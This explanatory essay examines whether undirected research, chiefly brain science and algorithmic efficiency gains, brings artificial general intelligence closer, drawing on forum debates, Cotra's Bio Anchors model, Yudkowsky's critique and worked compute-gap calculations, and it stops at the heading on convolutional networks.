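# Do brain science and algorithmic efficiency gains bring artificial general intelligence closer?

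## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Under some definitions it must be as competent as an ordinary adult, and under others as competent as a skilled professional in every field. Several companies are openly trying to build AGI, but a great deal of research that may be relevant to it has other purposes. Neuroscientists map brains to understand them or to treat disease, and engineers shorten calculations to save money. Some forecasters think such work still brings AGI closer, because it supplies parts that any AGI project will need.

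Neuroscience is the study of the brain and the rest of the nervous system, from the chemistry of a single nerve cell to the way brain regions work together when a person reads or plans a route. It interests AI researchers because the human brain is the one system that everyone agrees has general intelligence. A correct account of how the brain learns and reasons would therefore describe at least one way to build such a system.

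An algorithm is a procedure that turns an input into an output in definite steps, such as long division. In most current AI, a learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. People who speak of "the algorithms for AGI" usually mean this learning procedure together with the design of the model. Neuroscientists use the word similarly, for the procedures that brain cells carry out rather than the cells themselves.

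Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a plain-language guide to one method of forecasting, describes training as an expensive, brute-force alternative to programming. Developers show a model many pictures of dogs and cats until it gives the right answers, instead of writing out instructions for telling them apart. Every example takes processing power, and the total depends on the size of the model and the nature of the task. By 2021, a single training run could cost millions of dollars.

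Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given result. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon gave an example from chess in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a book chapter on the prospects for human-level AI. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. Six years later, Deep Junior played at about that level with 0.015 trillion, a hundredth as much. Much of Deep Blue's hardware worked only for chess, so its figure is an estimate of what a general-purpose computer would have needed. That estimate ranges from 1 to 3 trillion, so the gain is between about 67-fold and 200-fold.

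A "better algorithm" can mean one that achieves a known result with less computation, or one that does something no earlier method could do with any practical amount of computation. Deep Junior was better in the first sense, because it did what Deep Blue had already done with less computation. For anyone who has a working method, a hundredfold gain of this kind has much the same effect as having a hundred times as many chips. Efficiency measurements track the reduction in computation for a known result, but much of the dispute about AGI concerns results that nobody has yet achieved.

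### Undirected research

Undirected research here means research that is not aimed at AGI. Some of it is outside AI altogether, such as tracing the wiring of an insect's brain, speeding up a standard calculation, or designing chips for video games. The rest is work within AI that aims at a cheaper or narrower product, such as a translation service that costs half as much to run or a program that only reads X-rays.

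The two grades raise different doubts. When a biologist publishes a finding about insects, AI researchers may not notice it, or may not be able to turn it into working code. A team that cuts the cost of a translation service doesn't face these obstacles, because it uses the same software and attends the same conferences as the people who build the most capable models. The doubt in that case is whether an improvement made for translation would help a system that must do everything.

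A project's grade depends on its purpose, but purposes can overlap. A company that hopes to build AGI also sells products, and its engineers may cut the cost of a chatbot for commercial reasons and then use the same technique in the next large model. This makes the second grade hard to measure on its own. The argument requires only that the other work would make a difference by itself, even if some people are working on AGI.

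### Where the argument appears

Muehlhauser and Salamon listed developments that could speed up AI, most of them undirected. More hardware lets existing brute-force methods run faster and makes it easier to experiment with new designs. Massive datasets of words that people had transcribed and translated had already produced the largest advances in speech recognition and translation software. The list also includes better algorithms, with the chess example, and the growth of science as a whole. It includes progress in neuroscience because insight into how the brain achieves intelligence can inform attempts to build it in silicon. While working on the chapter, they wrote that it was unclear which of these factors would help, but likely that some would across a broad range of scenarios. This claim is cautious because it could still hold if any one factor didn't help.

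On the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the argument came up as an answer to a sceptic. In September 2021 a user called Venky1024 posted *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning*, arguing that deep learning, the training of networks of many layers of simple units, works far better than anyone can explain. Its designers have heuristics, but they settle much of a model's structure by trial. Venky1024 concluded that when these experts forecast AGI, they may be watching rapid progress from the outside, much as a layperson does. In the discussion that followed, Venky1024 added that there was no reason to think the world was significantly closer to AGI than it had been in the 1950s. Venky1024 thought general intelligence would take something qualitatively different from GPT-3, then among the most capable language models, or AlphaGo, a program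 that plays the board game Go.

Another participant replied with a list of what goes into AGI:

- algorithms
- large numbers of inexpensive chips that can do many calculations per second
- technology for fast communication between the chips
- infrastructure for managing large jobs on clusters of computers
- software and expertise for splitting an algorithm into parts that run at the same time
- a general willingness to spend millions of dollars, and to design custom chips, in order to run a learning algorithm
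- tools for writing, debugging and optimising code

The list ended with "etc.", so its author did not think it complete. Only the algorithms were in dispute. The reply was that even if they had not improved at all since the 1950s, the other items had improved massively, so "once we get the algorithms, at least everything else will be ready to go", which nobody could have said in the 1950s.

The same participant then took back the supposition. AI research includes more than GPT-3 and AlphaGo. Some people argue that AGI will owe more to probabilistic graphical models and causal diagrams, which represent how facts relate to one another and what causes what. If they are right, researchers have still learned something about algorithms that matters to AGI. Even people who think it will take centuries more work to understand the brain would not say that neuroscientists have learned nothing about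 its algorithms since the 1950s.

Venky1024 conceded that computing power, infrastructure and large datasets had unquestionably grown and were central to what deep learning had achieved, and that algorithms in general had made "incredible progress". But the sceptic did not accept that progress towards AGI was significant. On a scale from 0 to 100, it might be at 5 or 0.05. Neuroscientists knew how signals travel through the brain and which sensations activate which cells, and they had theories of how a newborn's wiring might encode learning algorithms. Venky1024 called this "piece-meal knowledge", still several steps away from explaining abstract thought.

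Venky1024 also did not expect raw compute to fill the gap, because the brain could in principle be wired in so many ways that a blind search for the right arrangement might never succeed. The other participant had pointed out that a finite number of genes wires up the brain, and asked whether AGI had to copy the brain's exact algorithm. Venky1024 agreed that an exact copy was unnecessary and that good starting assumptions would shrink the search, but doubted that anyone could say by how much.

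Both sides offered reasons but no measurements, and the sceptic's view of what AI systems can do dates from 2021. The exchange is useful mainly because it narrows the disagreement. Both participants agreed that most of the ingredients had improved, but they disagreed about how much those improvements matter while the central ingredient is missing.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who concentrates on brain algorithms, made a related argument in 2025. He does not think that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, lead to AGI, and he thought AGI was probably more than ten years away. But he argued that a new approach to AI could mature faster than earlier ones did. Its developers would start with plenty of chips and data centres, experts in splitting up large calculations, and software toolkits such as JAX, for fast numerical work, and Kubernetes, for running programs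 across many machines. Much less of this existed in 2018, and less still in 2012. People who regard current AI as a dead end can still accept his argument, because a new approach could use these resources even if the current one failed.

Elsewhere on the forum, in a discussion collected under *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*, Byrnes gave the example of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, which gained a function in 2023 that can make code run up to twice as fast. A user named titotal objected that engineers have presumably tuned much of this infrastructure to the current kind of AI, and that a different kind would have its own bottlenecks. The user compared Byrnes's reasoning to pointing in 2020 to all the computing resources behind Google searches and expecting language models to be instantaneous as a result. Byrnes partly agreed. He said that some tools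 would carry over and others would not, and that those that did would let later researchers work faster. He added that people already used JAX for many calculations unrelated to deep learning. Yarrow Bouchard, whose post had started the discussion, thought it reasonable to expect help from tools that can run any kind of software, but doubted that PyTorch would be much use outside deep learning.

### The four premises

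The argument can be set out as follows:

1. AGI needs several ingredients.
2. Undirected research adds to some of them.
3. The additions reach the people who build AI.
4. They count even while other ingredients are missing.

Therefore AGI gets closer without work aimed at it.

The conclusion doesn't specify how much closer AGI gets, so a person can accept it and still expect AGI to take a century. It also leaves open whether "closer" refers to time, remaining work or something else. For the argument to succeed, a single line of research has to satisfy all of the last three premises. If brain maps contained valuable ideas that never reached AI developers, and developers adopted software that contributed nothing to AGI, each premise would have an example in its favour but the conclusion would not follow. Brain science and algorithmic efficiency therefore need to be examined separately, and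 one may satisfy the premises even if the other does not.

"Ingredient" in the opening premise means anything whose absence would stop an AGI project or make it far more expensive. People can divide the ingredients as they like. Muehlhauser and Salamon, for example, list data separately, and the forum reply does not. The argument requires only that there be more than one ingredient, because otherwise undirected research could help only by supplying everything AGI needs. A critic can deny this and hold that AGI depends on a single discovery about intelligence, after which any rich company could buy the rest.

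Brain science and efficiency work would add to different parts of the list. A finding about how the brain learns could be used in the algorithms themselves. Efficiency gains mostly let existing chips do more, although they can also let researchers try designs that previously needed too much compute. A critic can deny that either adds to the list by arguing that AGI will work on principles unlike those of the brain or of the models that engineers are now making more efficient.

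Economists use the word spillover for a benefit that research aimed at one goal brings to a different goal, and the third premise is that spillovers into AI occur. They can occur when AI developers read published papers, download free software, buy chips designed for other customers, or hire people from other fields. A critic can deny that the results arrive in usable form, because specialists in one field do not read the work of another, companies keep their methods secret, or, as titotal suspected, the tools are too specialized for their original use.

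The remaining premise concerns timing. Until someone builds AGI, at least one ingredient is missing or inadequate. According to the forum reply, the ingredients already developed keep their value in the meantime and leave less to do once the last one is found. A critic can deny that having them shortens the search for the missing one, and so deny that partial advances add up to progress towards AGI at all.

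## What it means for AGI to be closer

When people say that AGI is closer than it used to be, they may mean any of four things:

1. More of the parts that AGI needs exist.
2. The compute gap has shrunk. This gap is the factor by which the compute needed to build AGI, with the best methods of the day, exceeds the compute that the largest projects can use.
3. The expected date of AGI is earlier than it would otherwise have been.
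4. Developers have covered a larger fraction of the whole distance.

These often go together, but not always. Engineers might write a new tool for running calculations on many chips at once. That adds one more part, but if the old tools were already good enough, it doesn't shrink the compute gap. Or a team might halve the compute needed to train a model. That halves the gap, but it may not change the expected date, because AGI projects may be waiting for an idea rather than for chips, or another team may have been about to publish the same technique.

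The expected date of AGI can also change while the gap stays the same. If a government lifts a ban on large data centres, the expected date becomes earlier that day, although nothing new has been built. The gap can even shrink while the date gets later. If a chip shortage holds a year's growth in compute to threefold instead of the expected fivefold, the gap still shrinks that year, but AGI is expected later than it was before the shortage.

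This matters for the argument about undirected research because it is easy to take evidence for one meaning as evidence for another. The reply to Venky1024, the sceptic on the EA Forum, listed parts that existed in 2021 but not in the 1950s. That is good evidence that more parts exist, but it does not show that any particular piece of research made the expected date earlier. Showing that would require comparing what happened with what would have happened without the research, which nobody can observe.

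### The scale from 0 to 100

The fraction covered is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires knowing the endpoint. A hiker who has walked five kilometres has covered half of a ten-kilometre route but only a twentieth of a hundred-kilometre one. This is why Venky1024 could not say whether AI stood at 5, 0.5 or 0.05 on a scale from 0 (the 1950s) to 100 (AGI). No amount of information about past progress would have settled this, because the uncertainty was about how far away the final stage was.

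The fraction of the way developers have come to AGI also depends on the unit used to measure progress. Suppose AGI requires a million times the compute now available, and compute then grows a thousandfold. Developers would be halfway there measured in tenfold increases, having made three of the six they need, but they would have only a thousandth of the FLOP they need.

The other three meanings do not require an endpoint. A new method can halve the compute that AGI needs whether the gap was a hundredfold or a trillionfold. Someone can therefore accept that more parts exist and that the gap has shrunk, as Venky1024 more or less did for computing power and infrastructure, without knowing what fraction of the distance has been covered.

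All four differ from learning that AGI was already closer than people thought. Suppose neuroscientists find that the brain uses a tenth of the computation they had assumed, and forecasters lower their estimates of what AGI needs. The forecasters would expect AGI earlier, but the finding would not by itself make it arrive earlier, because what AGI needs would not have changed. The finding could still bring AGI forward indirectly, for example by persuading an investor to pay for a larger data centre, but the direct cause would then be the data centre.

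### The compute gap in numbers

Forecasters usually work with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of current algorithms relative to an earlier set. Doubling the number of chips doubles effective compute, and so does a method that needs half as many chips to get the same result.

Suppose that AGI needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest training runs. Suppose also that the physical compute in these runs grows fivefold each year and that algorithmic efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year. The number of years until the gap closes is the logarithm of the gap divided by the sum of the logarithms of the two growth rates:

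years = ln(1,000,000) / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 13.8 / (1.61 + 1.10) ≈ 5.1

Without algorithmic gains, the ln 3 term drops out and the answer is about 8.6 years. In this example, better algorithms bring the date forward by three and a half years.

A single improvement saves much less time. If a new method halves the compute AGI needs, on top of the usual yearly gains, it saves about three months (ln 2 / ln 15 of a year). The saving is the same however large the gap is, because halving the requirement always removes one doubling of effective compute, which takes about three months at this rate of growth.

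A lasting change in the rate of progress shifts the arrival of AGI by an amount that depends on the size of the gap. Suppose that AGI needs a million times today's effective compute, and that a tenth of the yearly algorithmic gain, measured in logarithms, comes from undirected research. Without that research, efficiency would grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of threefold, and the gap would take 5.3 years to close instead of 5.1, a delay of about 2.6 months. If AGI needed a trillion times today's effective compute, the delay would be about 5.2 months, because the loss would recur over twice as many years. These figures assume that nobody replaces the missing research. The delay would be shorter if AI companies did the work themselves a little later.

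All these inputs are illustrative, but the growth rates are close to published ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, estimates that training compute for the largest models has recently grown about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. If the fivefold trend continued, physical compute would grow about 3,000-fold by 2030, according to the report. It also cites forecasts that physical compute could grow 125-fold by then, or about 2.6-fold a year over five years, without running into hard limits on energy, chips or data. The table applies these rates to the same millionfold gap.

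| Physical compute, growth per year | Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Years to close the gap | Months saved by one extra halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | none | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| 5x | 2x | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 5x | 3x | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 5x | 6x | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 2.6x | none | 14.3 | 8.6 |
| 2.6x | 3x | 6.7 | 4.0 |

A single improvement saves less time when the field is moving quickly, because developers would soon have made up the difference anyway. The date AGI arrives depends more on algorithms when physical compute grows slowly. With compute growing 2.6-fold a year, a steady threefold gain in efficiency brings that date forward by more than seven years. Bengio and colleagues think compute growth could slow, because companies may cut their very large investments in data centres if these do not earn enough revenue. Progress would then rely more on algorithms, but experts disagree about how long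 efficiency gains can last, especially after 2030.

The figure of a million is the least supported input, because nobody knows from experience how much compute AGI takes, whereas the growth rates come from records of past training runs.

### Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, made the fullest attempt to estimate that number. People call her report Bio Anchors because she took her reference points from biology. The blogger Scott Alexander described it in detail in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is not quite the same as AGI, but Alexander thought transformative AI would probably have to be about as smart as a person.

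The model begins with the computing power of the brain, which Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, had estimated at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Most experts gave numbers in that range, and a simple calculation gives a figure in the middle of it. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other. Each passes on a signal, or spike, about once a second, and a spike probably does about as much work as one floating-point operation. That makes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The range is wide partly because equating a spike with one operation is a judgement. Some research suggests that nerve cells also compute within their branches, which a count of spikes leaves out.

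Cotra then looked at other cases where engineers and evolution had solved similar problems, and estimated that an artificial system would need ten times as much computation as the brain. A human-level model would therefore need about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run. A Japanese supercomputer could already do ten times that. But training a model takes far more compute than running it, and Cotra had no direct way to calculate one from the other, so she used six estimates of training compute and gave each a weight.

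| Anchor | What it supposes | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain does while a child grows up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network learns from feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Genome | The model has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has units of information | 10³³ | 10% |
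| Long horizon | A brain-sized network learns from feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains did during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra's weights add up to 90 per cent. The horizon is how long a learner must wait to find out how well it did, which is about a second for someone playing a slot machine and may be ten years for someone starting a company. Training with a longer horizon takes more compute because each lesson takes longer, and Cotra's compute estimates rise a thousandfold with each step up in horizon length.

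The lifetime figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second multiplied by the roughly 10⁹ seconds of growing up. The evolution figure is the product of the 10¹⁶ seconds for which animals have had nerve cells, the roughly 10²⁰ animals alive at any time, and 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal. That last number is the rate for a nematode, a tiny worm, applied to every animal because nematodes are so numerous that the others hardly affect the total. The table spans seventeen orders of magnitude.

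Cotra turned these amounts into dates by estimating when somebody could afford them. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more money than exists. She assumed three trends would make such a run affordable. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach a billion dollars in 2025 and then double every two years. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years.

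Cotra based the algorithmic rate mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards transformative AI because image recognition researchers could aim directly at a simple test. Nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so the compute needed to train one could fall only as a by-product of improvements to other systems. Cotra accepted the spillover premise in this setting, but reduced the rate because she doubted that all the gains would carry over.

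The result was a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50 per cent chance by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. When Alexander tried less optimistic assumptions about spending, economic growth and chip prices, together with different weights and the faster 16-month rate for algorithms, the median moved only to about 2065.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). His first example was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 had predicted human-level AI by about 2010. Moravec had studied the retina, concluded that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, and worked out when supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, almost exactly when he had predicted, but human-level AI did not follow.

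According to Yudkowsky, the timing of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power AGI needs at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but the growth of knowledge is much harder to measure, and they know almost nothing about how the computing power needed depends on knowledge. They would need all three to forecast AGI's arrival reliably.

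AGI research and brain science are still relevant in Yudkowsky's picture, because anyone who adds to the understanding of cognition may reduce the compute that AGI needs and so bring it closer. But he argues that nobody can tell how many years closer the new knowledge brings AGI.

Yudkowsky also denied that the amount of computation the brain uses shows how much an AGI will need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy differently. He thought comparing computation would seem just as absurd to people who knew how brains and future AGIs compute.

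Yudkowsky's third objection was to how Cotra treated progress in algorithms. If algorithms had steadily halved the compute required every two to three years, then the techniques of 2006 should be able to reproduce any achievement of 2021 with about fifty times as much compute. He thought this was plainly false, because the methods of 2006 could not have played Go at a professional level even with that much more compute. He thought AGI would come from a different approach, not from a faster version of the current one.

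The replies Alexander collected suggest that steady efficiency gains and breakthroughs may be harder to separate than this implies. Mark Xu proposed that every algorithm has a range of compute within which adding more helps, and beyond which it improves very slowly. New algorithms are somewhat more efficient within the old range, but their main advantage is that they keep improving beyond it. Old and new methods would therefore perform similarly on small computers and very differently on large ones.

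Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had advised Cotra, used chess to compare progress in hardware and software. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship while spending about a fiftieth as much on compute as the winner did. With modern hardware, it could have spent less than a thousandth as much. By this measure, hardware had contributed more than software. But if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, Christiano said, software looks far more important, because the old programs basically cannot reach that level however much compute they use.

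The compute gap therefore depends on the result people want. If the older method could reach that result with enough chips, an algorithmic improvement is equivalent to a definite increase in chips. Otherwise, perhaps no increase would match the improvement, and a formula like the one in the worked example no longer applies. Nobody has built AGI, so nobody can be sure that current methods could reach it.

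Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread what the model was for. Cotra was estimating when developers could afford to build AGI by training an enormous network in the way she described, not predicting that they would build it that way. By then, somebody would probably have done so or found a cheaper way. On this reading, her dates are a soft upper limit, and a new approach to AI could only make AGI arrive earlier than they suggest. Cotra still treated them as a rough central estimate, because she thought other obstacles, such as a lack of suitable data, might delay AGI.

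He answered the comparison with watts similarly. If AI systems had steadily improved as they used more power, and had begun to show insect-like abilities when they used about as much power as an insect, he would have found a forecast based on power interesting too. He thought ability was related to computation in roughly this way, but not to power.

A soft upper limit still requires the compute-heavy route to work. Yudkowsky suspected that it would not, and that a network with GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Jennifer Lin, in *Biological Anchors External Review*, raised a related problem with the evolution anchor. Matching evolution's compute is enough only if researchers can describe a set of designs that includes one capable of AGI and is small enough to search, and Lin points out that they do not know how to do this. If Lin is right, even 10⁴¹ FLOP would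 not guarantee AGI.

Yudkowsky also brought up Platt's law, a jibe that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median forecast was 32 years. The forecaster Matthew Barnett tested the law on a collection of past predictions and found that their trend line fitted it poorly, although the fit improved when he excluded predictions for dates after 2100. A forecast that puts strong AI thirty years away can still rest on good reasons.

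### Which number was wrong

By early 2026, most people in the debate expected AGI sooner than Cotra had. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander wrote that forecasts now ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates came mainly from people who think the current approach will fail. He reexamined Cotra's model to find which assumptions had caused the difference.

The anchors that critics had ridiculed mattered little. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so using only the medium-horizon estimate barely changes the model's dates. Cotra's estimates of spending growth and the falling price of compute were also close. She did not account for developers running their training for longer, which made her estimates somewhat too cautious.

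The large error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra had assumed would raise efficiency by about 30 per cent a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, put the actual growth at about 200 per cent, or a tripling each year. Over ten years, Cotra's rate multiplies efficiency by about 14 and Epoch's by about 59,000. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this than on the other three main parts of her model.

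Alexander also described a 2025 recalculation by John Crox, who put Epoch's figures into a later version of the model. Tom Davidson had published that version in 2023, adding a term for AI systems that speed up AI research, and his median date was 2043. Epoch's figures moved the median to 2030. Epoch put growth at 3.6-fold a year for physical compute and threefold for efficiency, or about 10.7-fold combined after rounding. At that rate, the millionfold gap in the worked example would close in about 5.8 years.

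The evidence for this correction is stronger for efficiency growth than for the date of AGI. Researchers can estimate efficiency growth from existing models, but AGI has not arrived, so Alexander was comparing an old forecast of the date with newer forecasts. The revised model could be wrong in the same way as the original if another input is badly off.

The correction also combines two separate events. Better algorithms between 2020 and 2025 reduced the compute needed for a given result, which shrank the gap whether or not anyone measured the improvement. Forecasters moved their dates when they found out how fast this was happening.

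Some critics had spotted the weakness early. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model really depended on one or two inputs, chiefly the falling price of compute, and mentioned in passing that the algorithmic estimate rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also objected that she gave the rate as a single number, without allowing that it might be wrong or change. If she had entered a range, the model would have given more weight to early dates.

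David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog, found another problem, which Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra had estimated that artificial systems were about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or some 300 times, worse than the brain. Her evidence included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These have little to do with the algorithms of 2020, and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Even a thousandfold gain in algorithmic efficiency over the previous twenty years would hardly have changed the estimate. This is a serious flaw because the starting point of a model of how far away AGI is ought to depend on how good the algorithms already are.

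Alexander concluded that most of the model had held up. He thought progress had been smooth enough to measure as effective compute, with no shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, disputes this. Since 2024, developers have made models more capable by using more computation when the models answer questions, as well as during training. The reply argues that a forecast based on training compute would miss this kind of change. It notes that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter answered that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so the method gave a one-off boost and barely changed the long-run trend.

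The same reply objects to multiplying rough guesses. This works well when each guess is slightly off, because errors in different directions partly cancel. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of less than five. But the method fails when one guess has no connection with reality, and averaging that guess with others does not help. The guess about how much compute AGI requires may be of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who admired Cotra's framework, kept the calculation but replaced her biological anchors with his own estimate of the compute AGI needs.

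### Where brain science enters the model

Brain science supplied many of the model's inputs, such as the number of synapses, how often they pass on a signal, how much work each signal does, and how long a brain takes to mature. Better measurements of these would narrow the forecast without bringing AGI any closer, because developers would still need the same amount of compute. The top of Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power is 10,000 times the bottom. If the compute AGI needs were proportional to the brain's computing power, the whole range would correspond to about 3.4 years at the worked example's growth rate of 15-fold a year. Neuroscientists who settled where in the range the brain falls could move a forecast by up to that much.

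Neuroscientists would change when AGI arrives if they discovered how the brain learns and developers could use the method. Byrnes examined this case in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He assumed that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm, that this algorithm is fundamentally different from those used in deep learning, that people could understand it but nobody does yet, and that somebody will work it out before anyone builds transformative AI by another route. He said he did not entirely believe these assumptions.

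If all this is true, the lifetime anchor deserves much more than the 5 per cent weight that Cotra gave it. Cotra was sceptical partly because a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2019, which several companies could have afforded, yet none had produced transformative AI. Byrnes replied that companies could not have used an algorithm that nobody had discovered. Cotra had also pointed out that current models need far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Byrnes attributed this to deep learning and argued that a brain-like algorithm should learn from about as little data as a brain.

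Cotra had multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000 to allow for machines being less efficient than brains. Byrnes thought this counted the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already estimated the computation needed to imitate a brain on a computer. A computer doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would use roughly 200 kilowatts, about 10,000 times as much power as a brain. Byrnes expected the right factor to be well below one after a few years of improvement, because an engineer who knows what a circuit of nerve cells computes does not have to simulate the cells. His example was a ring of thirty neurons with a wave of activity circling it, which a programmer could replace with one line of code for a sine wave.

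Byrnes concluded that once somebody understood the algorithm, training transformative AI could plausibly cost less than $10 million, and reliable, large-scale systems for training it could plausibly be less than ten years away. By "plausibly" he meant a probability of more than about 25 per cent. Deep learning had taken about seven years to get from its first great success in image recognition in 2012 to a language model with more than a billion adjustable numbers. He guessed that a new algorithm would take three to six years to make similar progress, because much of the hardware and expertise would carry over.

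The largest training runs have since passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues. That is a hundred times the lifetime figure before Cotra's adjustment. On Byrnes's assumptions, there is therefore already enough compute for a brain-like algorithm, and reducing the compute that current deep learning needs would do little to bring AGI forward. The date would depend mainly on when somebody, possibly a neuroscientist, found the algorithm. If the assumptions are false, and larger versions of current models can reach AGI, the date depends much more on efficiency and chips.

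## What AI has taken from the study of the brain

If AGI requires an algorithm that neuroscientists might find, it matters how often AI systems have incorporated findings about the brain. The oldest example is the artificial neuron. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of simplified nerve cells could compute logical functions, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt proposed a way for such networks to learn from correction. Deep learning still uses networks of similar units. Researchers disagree about how much else the study of the brain has contributed, partly because they define "contribution" differently.

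Sometimes AI takes only loose inspiration from the brain: a finding suggests a direction, and engineers devise the method themselves. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), a review by four researchers at the AI company DeepMind, gives the example of dropout. This training technique switches off a random selection of a network's units for each training example, which helps the network cope with data it has not seen before. The idea came from the irregular firing of brain cells, but engineers can't work out from this how many units to switch off.

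When AI researchers borrow a specific mechanism from the brain, the neuroscience finding determines a particular part of the design. For example, a neural network that learns a second task tends to lose its ability to do the first. Neuroscientists had seen connections between brain cells grow during learning and stay larger for months, and had modelled connections that become harder to change depending on their history. DeepMind's researchers built a similar rule into a method called elastic weight consolidation. While the network learns the new task, the method pulls each connection toward its old value, more strongly for connections that mattered more to the old task.

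Convergence is the case where engineers devise an algorithm on their own and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain.

The argument about undirected research depends on which of these is common. A transferred mechanism has already added a new part to an AI system. Loose inspiration may save engineers time, but it is hard to say how much, because they might have tried the same thing anyway. Convergence adds no new part because engineers already have the algorithm. It can bring AGI closer only if it leads them to put more effort into that algorithm and the effort succeeds.

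### Searching for a design that works

Hassabis and colleagues argue that, of the vast number of possible designs for a machine with human-level intelligence, probably very few would work. The human brain is the only proof that any design works, so studying it should show engineers where to look. Venky1024, the sceptic on the EA Forum, was worried about this search through possible designs.

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the problem that a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The DeepMind researchers are interested in the brain's problems and procedures rather than in copying it cell by cell, because chips can replace the physical parts. They also expect neuroscience to help engineers choose between existing methods. If an algorithm performs disappointingly in a machine but turns out to be central to the brain, they think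 more work on it is likely to be worthwhile.

Hassabis and colleagues argue that AI still draws on neuroscience, sometimes without acknowledging it. Early image-recognition networks gave every pixel equal priority, whereas people and other primates look at a scene one part at a time. Engineers then built networks that take a series of glimpses, which worked well on cluttered images and used less computation. Another example is experience replay, which DeepMind used in a program that learned to play Atari video games. The program stores some of its experiences and learns from them again later. Hassabis and colleagues say this method came directly from a theory of how two memory systems in the brain work together, one that records events quickly and one that learns slowly.

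They were describing their own company's work, so they were well placed to know where its ideas came from. But knowing that an idea came from the brain does not show that it makes the system work. Engineers can test that only by removing or replacing the part based on that idea.

In a 2023 article quoted in Gershman's *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), Anthony Zador and colleagues called neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI. They argued that faster progress requires investment in basic research that combines the two fields, which they call NeuroAI. Their claim is broader than that of Hassabis and colleagues, who had said only that a better understanding of the brain could play a vital role.

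Samuel Gershman, who studies the brain at Harvard, thinks that ideas have mostly flowed the other way. Neuroscientists have to know what kind of structure to look for before they can find principles in their recordings, and they have often taken that idea from other fields. Information theory gave them models of how the brain encodes signals efficiently, statistical mechanics (a branch of physics) gave them models of memory, and statistics gave them models of how the brain weighs evidence before a decision.

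Gershman also sees a problem with looking to the brain for ideas. Almost anything counts as very loose inspiration, so the claim of influence loses its meaning. Engineers who want details have to decide which ones matter, and he thinks they cannot do this without a theory of the computation.

This is a good reason to doubt that more recordings will produce an algorithm by themselves, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that the brain narrows the search for one. Someone with two candidate algorithms can check which fits the recordings better, even if both came from engineering. Gershman accepts this use of neuroscience. He disagrees with Hassabis and Zador mainly about whether AI's methods came from the brain. The two best-known examples in this debate are convolutional networks and temporal-difference learning.

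### Convolutional networks

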